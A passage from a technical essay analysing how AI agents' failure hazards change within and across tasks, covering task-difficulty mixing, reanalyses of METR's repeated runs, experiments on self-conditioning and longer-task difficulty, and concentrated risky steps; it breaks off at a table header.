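Hamilton's Weibull fits to METR's results gave most models a k of about 0.6. A k below 1 could mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task, but a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same k even if each task's hazard is constant. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a hazard of 0.1 per step and the other half 0.001, and nobody knows in advance which tasks are which. At the first step, the hazard for the whole pool is the average, about 0.05. Runs on the hard tasks then stop quickly, so easy tasks make up more and more of the runs still going, and the pool's hazard falls.

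| Steps completed | Share of remaining runs on hard tasks | Pooled hazard at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.051 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.027 |
| 20 | 11% | 0.012 |
| 30 | 4% | 0.005 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.0015 |

By step 50 the pooled hazard is below 0.002, about a thirtieth of its starting value, although the hazard hasn't fallen for any individual task. The drop comes from difficulty mixing. Statisticians call the hidden differences between tasks frailty.

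Each run in the example is still memoryless for a supervisor who knows which kind of task the agent is on. A supervisor who doesn't know gets evidence from how long the run has lasted. After seeing the agent reach step 50, they can be 99.5% sure that the task is easy, and can reasonably check on the agent less often.

The pooled hazard can be written as an average. If each task has a constant hazard h, the pooled survival curve is S(t) = E[exp(−ht)], where E is the average over tasks, and the hazard among runs still going is

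h̄(t) = E[h exp(−ht)]/E[exp(−ht)].

Differentiating gives

dh̄/dt = −(variance of h among the runs still going at t).

When runs with different constant hazards are pooled, the pooled hazard falls at a rate equal to the variance of the hazards among the remaining runs. A variance is never negative, so the pooled hazard cannot rise. It falls until all the remaining runs have the same hazard. Mixing therefore cannot explain why the pooled hazard rose late in the marshmallow experiment for two of the models.

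Mixing also makes the mean free path a poor guide to individual runs. In the example, the average run lasts 505 steps, but the median run lasts only 33. Dividing total steps by the number of stops would give the right mean, but an exponential law with that mean would predict that 91% of runs last at least 50 steps and 2% last at least 2,000. The true figures are 48% and 7%. For a given mean, mixing makes both early stops and very long runs more common.

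### Aircraft and clouds

Frank Proschan of Boeing met this problem in 1963 when he studied failures of the air-conditioning systems in a fleet of jet aircraft. In the pooled data, the failure rate seemed to decrease with time, as if the equipment got better with use. But for each aircraft, the times between failures followed an exponential distribution, with a constant rate that differed from one aircraft to another. Proschan explained the pooled result with a theorem that a mixture of distributions whose failure rates never rise also has a failure rate that never rises. He suggested that falling failure rates in other fields might have the same cause.

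Proschan could analyze each aircraft separately because each had failed many times. The equivalent for agents is data from many runs on the same task.

Light passing through a cloud is a closer parallel to steps within a task. The light normally fades exponentially with depth. Kostinski (2001), in *On the extinction of radiation*, traced this to the assumption that the obstacles in its path are placed randomly and independently. If they clump, light often fades more slowly, even when their average density is the same everywhere. Clumping makes the number of obstacles vary more from ray to ray, so more rays meet none.

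Kostinski and Shaw, in *Possible Implications of Droplet Clustering for Radiative Transfer in Clouds*, checked this in a simulation. They sent a million photons into each of three clouds with the same droplet density n and cross-section per droplet σ, and therefore the same mean free path by the usual formula, 1/(nσ). The light faded exponentially when the droplets were at random positions, more slowly when they were clumped, and faster than exponentially when they were kept a minimum distance apart.

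The derivation for a beam rules out such cases because it assumes that every particle still in flight has the same chance of colliding next. In a clumped medium, the particles still in flight have mostly travelled along clear paths, and the path ahead of them is more likely to be clear too. Kostinski (2002), replying to a comment on *On the extinction of radiation*, pointed out that the differential equation behind the law already implies perfect randomness on small scales.

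For an agent, the obstacles are the steps at which it would fail. Kostinski and Shaw found that when the correlations are short-range, the decay becomes exponential again deeper in the cloud, at a lower rate. If an agent's hard steps come in short bursts, the exponential law should likewise return over long tasks, with a lower failure rate than the average hazard suggests. Differences between whole tasks don't average out, because each run stays within one task.

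### Why shared causes raise the chance of complete success

If the average failure rate per step is fixed, an agent is more likely to get every step right when all the steps share a cause of failure than when they fail independently. The next table compares four ways of distributing failures over tasks of 100 steps. In every row, steps fail 1% of the time on average.

| How failures are distributed | Tasks completed |
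|---|---|
| Every task has exactly one fatal step, at a random position | 0% |
| Every step fails independently with a 1% chance | 37% |
| Steps fail 0.1% of the time in half the tasks and 1.9% in the other half | 53% |
| Every step fails in 1% of tasks, and no step fails in the rest | 99% |

A run ends at its first failure, so any further failures that the same task would have caused have no effect. The same number of potential failures therefore stops fewer tasks when they are concentrated in a few tasks than when they are spread as evenly as possible, with each in a different task.

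The general argument needs only the shape of one function. If a task's failure rate per step is p, the chance of completing n steps is (1 − p)^n, which is convex in p: it falls steeply at first and then flattens out. The average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average, so

E[(1 − p)^n] ≥ (1 − E[p])^n.

The right-hand side is the prediction for identical tasks with the average failure rate. The two sides are equal only if all tasks have the same p (or n is 1).

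The result holds only under two conditions. First, the average must include steps that no run reached, such as step 80 of a task that every run fails at step 3. Logs leave those steps out, so the failure rate calculated from a log is usually lower than E[p]. Second, the distributions being compared must have the same average. An early mistake that makes later steps riskier correlates failures, but it also raises the average failure rate, so the chance of completing the task goes down.

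### How much METR's tasks differ

METR has models attempt each task repeatedly, which allows a check like Proschan's. METR reports that GPT-5 always solves about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range close to its 50% horizon. It never solves another third, and it solves the rest only on some attempts.

Equally difficult tasks would not produce this pattern. METR does six runs per task. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of succeeding at every task and the runs were independent, all six would have the same outcome on only 3% of tasks. METR found that they did on two-thirds. Differences in task length explain very little of the variation, since a log-logistic curve through GPT-5's two time horizons predicts success rates of 58% at 90 minutes and 44% at three hours. Most of the variation is between tasks that take people about the same time.

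The 83% agreement that Nguyen and Fithian found across 26 AI models also supports this. In their fullest statistical model, a task's difficulty for AI has three parts: one that depends on human time, one shared by all tasks of the same family, and one particular to the task. Each AI has a single number for its ability. They still expect an AI's runs on one task to agree more often than ability and difficulty predict, so they add a correlation between the runs. A single difficulty number per task cannot show that the task is easy for one AI and hard for another of the same overall ability. The same pool of tasks may therefore vary widely in difficulty for one agent and very little for another.

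Human time still predicts difficulty well across METR's full range. But because of the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They add that tasks longer than the current ones could show new flat or steep stretches, which would undermine any extrapolation of the curve.

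Because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, an 80% horizon can have two meanings. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, distinguishes typical success, on a task of average difficulty for its length, from marginal success, on a task drawn at random from all tasks of that length. Someone who gives an agent whatever work comes up needs the marginal figure. Some randomly drawn tasks are very hard, so the marginal 80% horizon is shorter than the typical one, which Moss estimates is a difference of about a factor of ten.

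METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) mentions that a task's difficulty for AI may differ from the time it takes humans. METR had not thoroughly explored models that allow for this by March, but considered it relatively unlikely to move the horizons outside their confidence intervals. The shape of the success curve is more likely to be affected, because mixing tasks of different difficulty flattens the curve even where it leaves the 50% point unchanged.

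### One curve, many possible hazards

Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success curves like METR's, however precisely measured, cannot support Ord's later conclusion that an agent's hazard falls during a task.

When the hazard changes within tasks as well, the equation for the pooled hazard gains a second term:

dh̄/dt = (average change of h within tasks) − (variance of h between tasks),

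with both terms taken over the runs still going. A success curve gives only the total. A pooled hazard that falls may come from hazards that fall within each task, from constant hazards with some mixing, or from rising hazards with a lot of mixing.

To say how far this ambiguity extends, Zhao uses a model in which a task of human time t succeeds with probability

exp(−Z(t/s)^k).

Z is the task's difficulty, which multiplies its whole hazard. Z can have any distribution across tasks, provided the distribution is the same for short and long tasks. The exponent k is the same for all tasks and, if the prefix assumption holds, describes the hazard within a task.

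In this model, a log-logistic success curve with slope β is compatible with every k from β upwards, but no lower k. If a Weibull curve fits the pooled results, its shape is likewise a lower limit on k. These are only lower limits because mixing can only lower the pooled hazard. Hamilton's 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard within tasks that falls (for example, k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises in proportion to the time worked (k = 2).

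Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success curve is close to 59/(59 + t). Suppose that each task has a constant hazard λ per minute, and that λ varies across tasks according to an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/59. Averaging exp(−λt) over that distribution gives exactly 59/(59 + t). On this evidence, Ord's original idea of a half-life could be right for every individual task.

Zhao shows that the same is possible for any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less, that is, one whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. METR's figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 comfortably meet this condition. The mixing required is not unusual either. Zhao simulated data with a constant hazard in every task and widely varying difficulty, and a Weibull fit to that data gave a shape parameter of 0.53, lower than Hamilton found for most models.

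The k values of 0.45 to 0.58 for coding agents' turns are lower limits in the same sense. If users' requests differ in how quickly their turns tend to end, the rate of stopping within turns of one kind may fall more slowly than those values suggest, or not at all. Users seldom give an agent the same request many times, so researchers can rarely apply Proschan's check to their logs.

### Two runs of the same task

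Repeated runs contain the information that a single success curve lacks. Suppose an agent attempts the same task twice and the two runs are independent, apart from having the same difficulty. The chance that both succeed is the square of the chance for one:

exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) t/s)^k).

The right-hand side is the chance that a single run succeeds at a task 2^(1/k) times as long with the same difficulty Z. The equality holds for every Z, so it also holds for the average over tasks. The curve for "both runs succeed" is therefore the single-run success curve shifted by 1/k along a time axis where each doubling of length is one unit.

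If the hazard is constant, k is 1 and the factor is 2, so completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing a two-hour task once. If the hazard rises within a task, the second hour carries more risk than the first, so two one-hour tasks are easier than one two-hour task. With k = 2, they are as hard as a single task of about 1 hour 25 minutes. With k = 0.5, the hazard falls within a task, and they are as hard as a single four-hour task.

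GPT-5's results near its horizon allow a rough estimate of k. The estimate assumes a success curve with β = 0.8, which is close to GPT-5's, and a task length at which half of all runs succeed. The chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is then 33% if k = 0.8, 36% if k = 1 and 43% if k = 2. By METR's description, GPT-5 always solves a third of the tasks near its horizon and sometimes solves another third. If it succeeds in half of its runs on the tasks it sometimes solves, the chance that both runs succeed is a third plus a quarter of another third, or about 42%, which corresponds to a k of a little over 1.6.

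That estimate depends on three rounded fractions, but a separate set of fits is consistent with it. Zhao quotes work by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who measured the task length at which there is a 50% chance that four runs all succeed. Averaged over models, this length was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon on METR's older tasks and 2.39 times shorter on the newer ones. In Zhao's model this factor is 4^(1/k), so k is about 1.6 in both cases.

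Part of the method does not require the Weibull form. If difficulty multiplies a common hazard and has the same distribution at every task length, a shift of less than one unit anywhere on the curve shows that the average hazard rises at some point during a task. This still requires a good estimate of the curve, for which Zhao relies on the log-logistic form.

### Zhao's reanalysis of METR's runs

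Zhao applied the method to the two sets of individual runs METR has published. The older set has 41,629 runs on the original suite, and the newer has 24,008 runs on the enlarged suite. The sets share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests. Neither set contains the much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues reported on in November. Zhao counts a model as a frontier model if its 50% horizon is at least 100 minutes, which leaves five in the older set and ten in the newer.

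When all pairs of runs are used, the 95% interval for k lies entirely above 1 for all five frontier models in the older set and for nine of the ten in the newer set. No interval lies entirely below 1 in any of the analyses that Zhao treats as formal evidence, for frontier or weaker models. The repeated runs therefore provide no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks, though they don't rule this out for many of the weaker models.

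The most obvious weak point is the assumption that runs are independent. METR says that its infrastructure often breaks during an evaluation and that runs have to start again. If a fault ruins several runs launched together, the task looks harder and more consistent than it is, which would push the estimate of k upwards. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches, separated by at least an hour without a launch. All five frontier models in the older set still had intervals above 1. In the newer set, only five models had enough such pairs, and three of them had intervals above 1.

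| Model (newer set) | Slope β of success curve | k from runs in different batches | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 0.87 | 1.5 | 0.8–2.7 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 2.2 | 1.1–4.7 |
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 2.2 | 1.2–4.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.69 | 1.9 | 1.04–3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 1.8 | 0.95–3.6 |

All five success curves have slopes below 1, but all five estimates of k are above 1. The contrast is largest for Claude Opus 4.6, whose pooled results had suggested the steepest fall in the hazard. But the intervals are wide, and Zhao did not correct them for the number of models and analyses. The intervals also leave out uncertainty about the human times. When ErnestScribbler included that uncertainty, the intervals around METR's horizons widened by 14%.

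There is little direct evidence about correlation within batches. Zhao did not find that runs from the same batch agree more often than runs from different batches, but in simulations with a true excess correlation of 0.1, the test detected it at most 13% of the time. On the newer set, a correlation of about 0.26 would be enough to bring k back to 1 for the most sensitive of the ten frontier models.

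The choice of tasks makes a bigger difference. When Zhao kept only tasks whose length comes from timed human attempts, three of the five frontier models in the older set still had intervals above 1, but none of the ten in the newer set did. With only tasks whose length an expert estimated, none of the six models that could be analysed had an interval above 1. The smaller samples widened the intervals, but the estimates also moved towards a constant hazard. Across all eligible models in the newer set, the median estimate corresponds to a k of 1.5 with all tasks, 1.3 with timed tasks and 1.0 with estimated ones.

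Zhao names two possible reasons but could confirm neither. The first is error in the human times. Ordinary random error makes the shift look too large and k too small, so estimated lengths could hide a rising hazard. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the more accurately timed tasks also gave a lower k than the full set. The second is that the kind of task changes as length increases. In two of Zhao's worked examples, such a change turns a true k of 2 into estimates of 1.4 and 3.1. Until someone finds the cause, the newer set is weak evidence for a k above 1 at the frontier. The older set is better evidence, but its five models date from 2025, and Zhao did not repeat the cross-batch analysis on timed tasks alone.

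### The prefix assumption

Even a perfectly measured k would describe only how success changes from short tasks to long ones. Zhao must assume that a long task begins just like a short one (the prefix assumption) to interpret k as a measure of how the hazard changes during a task.

Suppose the hazard is constant within every task but higher in longer tasks, so that a task of length c has a hazard of ac per minute, where a is a constant. This could happen if larger projects have more files to keep track of from the first minute. The chance of completing the task is exp(−ac × c) = exp(−ac²), which is a Weibull curve with k = 2. The two-run method would correctly give a k of 2, but an analyst who relied on the prefix assumption would conclude that agents become steadily more likely to fail as they work, even though the hazard stays constant throughout each run.

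Zhao proves that no statistical method can solve this problem if the data record only whether each run succeeded. If an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, one can always draw a single declining survival curve through those chances. A model in which every short task is the opening of a longer one then fits the data perfectly. Results can contradict this model in special cases, such as when agents do better on longer tasks. But if long tasks have harder openings, this only makes the success curve steeper, as would a rising hazard within tasks.

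An anonymous submission that Zhao discusses has the same limit. It estimates the distribution of difficulty from METR's repeated runs without assuming a particular form, and also obtains values of k above 1. It states that such data cannot test its assumption that difficulty doesn't depend on length.

Turn times in deployment don't have this problem, because they record when each run stopped. A benchmark could supply the missing information if it recorded whether each run was still correct at a fixed checkpoint and if its short and long tasks began with the same steps. The strongest design runs the same task at two lengths and compares the results on the shared steps. Zhao ran this test on chains of arithmetic, and the models did worse on the shared steps when the chain was longer. If agents' tasks behave in the same way, k is about 2 in METR's data partly because longer tasks have harder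 openings, and the hazard within a run rises less than it would at that value of k.

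## Earlier errors and longer tasks that make later steps worse

Mixing tasks of different difficulty can only lower the pooled hazard over time, so a rising hazard must have another cause. Controlled experiments have found two such causes. A language model's own mistakes make further mistakes more likely while they remain in its context, the text it reads before each step. Early steps can also be harder in a longer task than the same steps are in a shorter one.

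### A task with nothing to plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) studies how earlier mistakes affect later steps, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each step it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the total.

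All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by step 15. That is an average failure rate of at least 4.5% per step, far above the rate at the first step. Models could look up numbers or add them almost perfectly over many steps when they did only one of these tasks. Most of the errors came from having to keep a running total as well.

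Sinha and colleagues scored each update separately, so a mistake in an old total didn't automatically make later steps wrong. Accuracy still fell as runs went on. The cause could have been the growing length of the context or the model's own mistakes accumulating in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at step 100.

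With an entirely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at step 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history increased, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. The largest models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at step 100 after a correct history, but they also got worse when it contained errors. The researchers set the error rate themselves, so harder inputs cannot explain the effect. They argue that training teaches a language model to continue a text in the most likely way, and that a list of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum.

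Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models trained to do it. Their accuracy at step 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training that rewards correct answers may have weakened their tendency to continue the text. These models also lose their earlier reasoning from the context after each step, and they didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Gemma 3 models that were only prompted to think step by step still showed the effect.

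The other remedies helped only partly. Showing the model just its most recent steps improved accuracy, and shorter windows worked better, but this is possible only because each new total depends only on the previous total and the new number. An agent fixing a bug may need something it read an hour ago. Asking models to check their previous total first helped Gemma 3 early on, but the checks filled its context and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely benefited and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself. Taking a majority vote among several answers at each step helped only marginally.

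### Errors that a run survives

Self-conditioning cannot make the first error happen sooner, because the history contains no errors until then. If the first error ends the run, the mean free path depends only on how often the agent fails after a history without errors. Self-conditioning matters when small errors that don't require human intervention, such as a failed command, make a serious error more likely later.

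*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested errors of this kind in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs that had no failed actions, but in only 6.7% of runs where failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the history. Task difficulty could explain this gap, since harder tasks lead to more failed actions and are also less likely to be completed.

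The researchers therefore paused runs a quarter or half of the way through and inserted up to three failed actions into the history. This didn't change the simulated house or the number of actions the agent had left. For comparison, they inserted neutral exchanges of the same length.

| Inserted exchanges | Change in success with failed actions | Change in success with neutral text |
|---|---|---|
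| 1 | −4.3 to −4.7 points | −0.9 to −2.3 points |
| 2 | −5.7 to −6.0 points | −3.0 to −3.8 points |
| 3 | −8.2 to −8.8 points | −5.6 to −5.9 points |

The failed actions lowered performance by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did, so errors do harm beyond lengthening the history. But with three insertions, neutral text alone produced about two-thirds of the loss, so the added length mattered more than the errors in this experiment.

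Deleting two real failures from the history raised success by 13.6 to 20 points. This gain is harder to interpret because deletion also shortens the context and was possible only in runs that already contained two failures. Agents can also learn from a failure. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type as an earlier one, compared with 47.5% of errors of a different type.

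It is uncertain how often self-conditioning causes failures in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read the annotations of failed runs on three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimated that this happened in 20% of failures on GAIA, which asks questions that require research, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it has no better idea, so self-conditioning could have caused a much smaller share of failures.

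### One wrong value, many wrong steps

An early error can also make later answers wrong without making the model any more error-prone. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, number the 400 records of a ledger as it processed them. After about a hundred records, he changed the number in one of the model's answers by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding one correctly but continued from the changed number, so every later number was wrong. When each new message began with the correct count, all 20 runs were right again within two steps.

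Serval also measured separate hazards for different parts of the work. In the undisturbed runs, the model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Its error rate in copying codes and adding two numbers stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, close to the constant rate that the exponential law requires, although the data don't rule out a moderate increase. But its error rate in recognising records it had already seen rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Part of this rise comes from the design, since a record can reappear 300 steps later only in a long run. The model also reported new records as old ones 39 times in the second half, compared with once in the first. An agent's total hazard can therefore rise because one component's hazard rises, even if the others stay constant.

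*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested how well three models tracked budgets, stock and similar quantities over 100 exchanges of matched difficulty. With the full conversation in context, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty exchanges. It stayed 52 to 59 percentage points higher when the models saw only the newest message and a correct summary of the current state. This comparison doesn't isolate self-conditioning, because an answer based on an old wrong value counts as a new mistake, and the summary both corrects the values and shortens the context. The models' reasoning remained much more coherent than accurate, so a supervisor looking for contradictions would have had little warning of the decline.

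All the models in Şenol's long experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence on newer models is mostly observational. In ALFWorld, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 succeeded in 80.5% of runs without a failed action and 33.3% of runs with one. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 60.2% of runs without a failed action and 42.9% of runs with one. Task difficulty could also explain these gaps.

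*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests more recent models on writing code for working 3D worlds. When a world required 13 successive steps, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 (running in Claude Code) scored about a fifth of what they scored on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex. Scores would fall with length even under a constant hazard, so these results don't show that later steps become harder. Today's leading models reason before they act, which may protect them from self-conditioning, but the evidence for this comes from Qwen3 models adding numbers.

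### The same steps in a longer task

A task's length can make its steps harder even before the model has made a mistake. In four preregistered experiments, Zhao gave models a starting value x₀ and two lists of coefficients, and asked for every value in the chain

xₖ = aₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ.

All values were single digits. The 24-step tasks were the first half of the 48-step tasks, with the same starting value and coefficients, so the prefix assumption would hold if the models did equally well on the first 24 steps of both.

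In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps of a task right less often when the task continued to step 48. With reasoning switched on, it attempted 100 tasks eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task and in 573 of 800 when the task was longer, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. It succeeded on those steps less often in the longer version for 65 of the tasks, more often for 17 and equally often for 18. With new sets of tasks, the drop was 12.8 to 14 points in the second experiment, depending on the model's settings, and 9.5 points in the third.

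In the second experiment, with the model developers' recommended settings, most of the loss from the longer task came just before the point where the short task ended. Up to step 18, the loss was only 2 points. Among runs still correct at step 18, the failure rate over steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the short task and 13.4% in the long one. Earlier wrong answers can't explain this difference, because these runs had none.

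To find the cause, Zhao added versions that varied the length of the lists separately from the number of values requested. One version supplied lists for 48 steps but asked for only the first 24 values. Because this required an extra sentence in the instructions, another version used the same sentence with the short lists. The fourth experiment repeated these comparisons with a different model, gpt-oss-20b, on tasks of 48 and 96 steps.

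| Change to the task | Loss for Qwen3-8B | Loss for gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the extra sentence | −3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Doubling the length of the lists | 11.5 points | 16.9 points |
| Asking for all the values (and dropping the sentence) | 1.3 points | 11.4 points |
| Total | 9.5 points | 31.5 points |

For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists account for a loss larger than the total, which the extra sentence partly offset with a gain (a negative loss) that could be due to chance. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists account for 54% of the loss, and asking for more values also clearly added to it. Some of gpt-oss-20b's long runs gave no usable answer, but even if all of those runs had been correct, the total loss would still be at least 22.8 points.

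The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's input, far too few to strain its context. They may make the right entry harder to find, and most of the wrong values could have come from a neighbouring entry. But because the values are single digits, a wrong value would often match a neighbouring entry by chance. The model also wrote 42% more text with the longer lists, so the extra reasoning may have caused some of the errors.

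Besides making shared steps harder, the long tasks became riskier as they went on. If the failure rate were constant within a task, a single run would get all 48 steps right as often as two separate runs both got the first 24 right. In Zhao's first experiment, single runs got all 48 right 49.5 percentage points less often than that, so for at least some tasks the second half was riskier than the first. This comparison uses only tasks of one length, so it doesn't need the prefix assumption.

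The extra risk disappeared when Zhao made steps 25 to 48 a separate task, starting from the correct value at step 24. The failure rate fell to between 1.4% and 4.6% for each block of six steps, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step task. The fresh start both shortened the lists and removed the model's earlier reasoning, so either change could explain the drop. In practice, someone or something would have to check the intermediate value first, because restarting from a wrong one would carry the error forward.

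Estimates of k from success curves can therefore be too high. In one setting of the second experiment, Zhao used the two-run method and got k = 5.2 from success on whole tasks of different lengths, and 3.6 from checkpoints within long runs. Both values mean that the hazard rises, but the first also includes the added difficulty of longer tasks.

It is unknown how far the result extends to agents. Zhao tested two open models on one kind of arithmetic, without tools or an environment that could reveal mistakes. The longer lists were in the input from the start, whereas a large software project may begin with the same few files as a small one.

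### Ten models on short and long tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) conclude in *Beyond pass@1* that agents' success declines faster as tasks get longer than a constant failure rate predicts. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally into four bands by how long the tasks take humans. Each model attempted each task three times in an ordinary agent loop and three times with a notepad for its own notes, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

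In the ordinary loop, mean success was 76.3% on short tasks (up to 5 minutes), 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours and 52.1% on longer ones. To test for a constant failure rate, Khanal and colleagues treated a task of 5 to 30 minutes as two short tasks in a row, and one of 30 minutes to two hours as four. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. At a constant failure rate, it would have completed 0.758⁴, or 33%, of tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, but it completed 22.2%. Mistral Nemo completed 12.1% of tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, also below its predicted 28.6%.

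These two models are not typical. The same calculation for all ten shows that eight did better in the third band than a constant failure rate predicts. Mistral Nemo completed 12.1% instead of the predicted 8.2%, and Mistral 24B completed 62.6% instead of 30%.

A factor of four is also too small if length is measured in human time, because tasks in the third band take people at least six times as long as those in the first. With a factor of six, all ten models do better than predicted, including Qwen3 30B, whose predicted success falls to 19%. The benchmark results therefore match METR's success curves, which also decline more slowly than an exponential in human time. As with METR's curves, differences in difficulty between tasks could hide a failure rate that rises during each task.

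Human time poorly predicted how much work the agents had to do. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of similar length need 15 to 25. Scores that give credit for partial completion fell from 0.90 in the shortest band to 0.44 in the longest for software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document tasks.

Khanal and colleagues also report that runs on longer tasks more often failed before completing the first part. The share of runs that did so rose from 1% in the shortest band to 25% in the longest for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. They attribute the increase to errors that make later errors more likely. Harder openings, like those in Zhao's experiments, would explain it more directly. But the first part of a long task is probably also more work, because every task has between three and six parts, whatever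 its length.

The notepad didn't help any model on tasks of 30 minutes or more, and it made six of the ten worse. Its contents went back into the context at every step. Khanal and colleagues blame the extra steps and text, and Wang and colleagues' result for neutral text makes that plausible. Unlike the notepad, the summaries in Şenol's experiment had the advantage of replacing the conversation, and they were always correct.

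### When correlated errors speed up the decay

In an appendix, Khanal and colleagues argue that positively correlated errors must make success decline faster than exponentially. They consider T steps that each fail with probability ε, and assume that any two steps fail together more often than they would by chance. The excess is ρε², where ρ is positive. From this they derive

P(all steps succeed) ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2).

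The bound is wrong, and a task of two steps shows why. The probability that both steps fail is ε² + ρε², so the probability that both succeed is

1 − 2ε + ε² + ρε² = (1 − ε)² + ρε².

Positive correlation raises this probability above its value for independent steps, but the bound subtracts the correlation term. The derivation starts from the fact that correlation makes the number of failures vary more between runs, but greater variation can mean more runs with no failures as well as more runs with many.

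Perfect correlation is a counterexample. If all the steps fail together in 1% of tasks and none fail in the rest, 99% of 100-step tasks succeed. But ρ is 99 here, so the bound would cap the probability of success at about 2 × 10⁻²². With three or more steps, positive correlation between pairs of steps doesn't determine whether complete success is more or less likely than if the steps were independent.

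To speed up the decay, the hazard among runs that haven't yet failed has to rise. Write hₜ for the hazard at step t. Then

P(all steps succeed) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T),

and this falls faster than exponentially if hₜ increases with t. Errors can cause such an increase only if the run survives them. In the earlier example of an agent whose hidden flaws raise its chance of stopping from 1% to 5% per step, about 36% of runs last 50 steps. A constant hazard would let 13% last 100 steps, but only 9% do.

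Khanal and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize reducing the correlation between errors over reducing the error rate. That could be good advice if it means stopping early errors from causing later ones, for example by restarting from a checked value. But if developers removed the correlation in the counterexample and left the average error rate at 1%, the share of tasks completed would drop from 99% to 37%.

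## Failures concentrated at particular steps

The constant-hazard assumption can fail even if errors never influence one another, because some steps may simply be riskier than others. Suppose a task has 95 routine steps that each fail 0.1% of the time. Five further steps, such as choosing a design or changing a live database, each fail 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is still the product of their success rates:

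0.9⁵ × 0.999⁹⁵ = 0.590 × 0.909 = 0.537.

The agent completes 54% of such tasks, the same share as if each of the 100 steps failed 0.62% of the time. Each step's hazard is the negative logarithm of its success rate, and the hazards add up across the task. The five risky steps contribute 0.527 and the other 95 contribute 0.095, so 5% of the steps account for about 85% of the total hazard.

The order of the steps affects when runs stop, but not how many finish. If the risky steps are steps 91 to 95, 91% of runs get through step 90, compared with 57% under a constant hazard. If they are the first five, 41% of runs stop by step 5, compared with 3% under a constant hazard. If they are spread evenly, at steps 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, the survival curve roughly follows the exponential but drops sharply at each risky step, and 84% of all stops happen at those five steps.

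The intervals between interventions would be exponential again if they were measured in accumulated hazard instead of steps. One risky step would then count as much as about 105 routine ones. This measure requires knowing the risks in advance, and they may not be visible in pooled data if the risky steps come at random positions in different tasks.

Uneven failure rates also affect which improvements are worth making. Halving the failure rate of the five risky steps would raise the completion rate to 70%, while making all 95 routine steps perfect would raise it only to 59%.

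### Document damage in single edits

Averages can make failures concentrated at particular steps look like gradual decline. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on DELEGATE-52, a Microsoft benchmark with 310 sets of documents from 52 professional fields. A model makes an edit, such as splitting an accounting ledger into one file per expense category, and then reverses it in a separate session. A perfect model would restore the original, so a program can measure the damage by comparing the two versions. Each run has ten such round trips.

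The three best models lost an average of about a quarter of a document's content over a run. Critical failures, which Laban and colleagues define as round trips that lower the score by at least 10 points, caused 81% to 97% of the total loss, depending on the model. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no critical failures in 62% of its runs.

These failures are more like a particle's collisions than like wear, but they don't show that some edits are riskier than others. If every edit had the same small chance of a critical failure, runs would still have a few large losses separated by clean stretches. The hazard of the first critical failure is a better test, and it can be calculated from the share of runs that have had one by each round trip.

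| Model | Hazard in round trip 1 | Average, round trips 1–5 | Average, round trips 6–10 |
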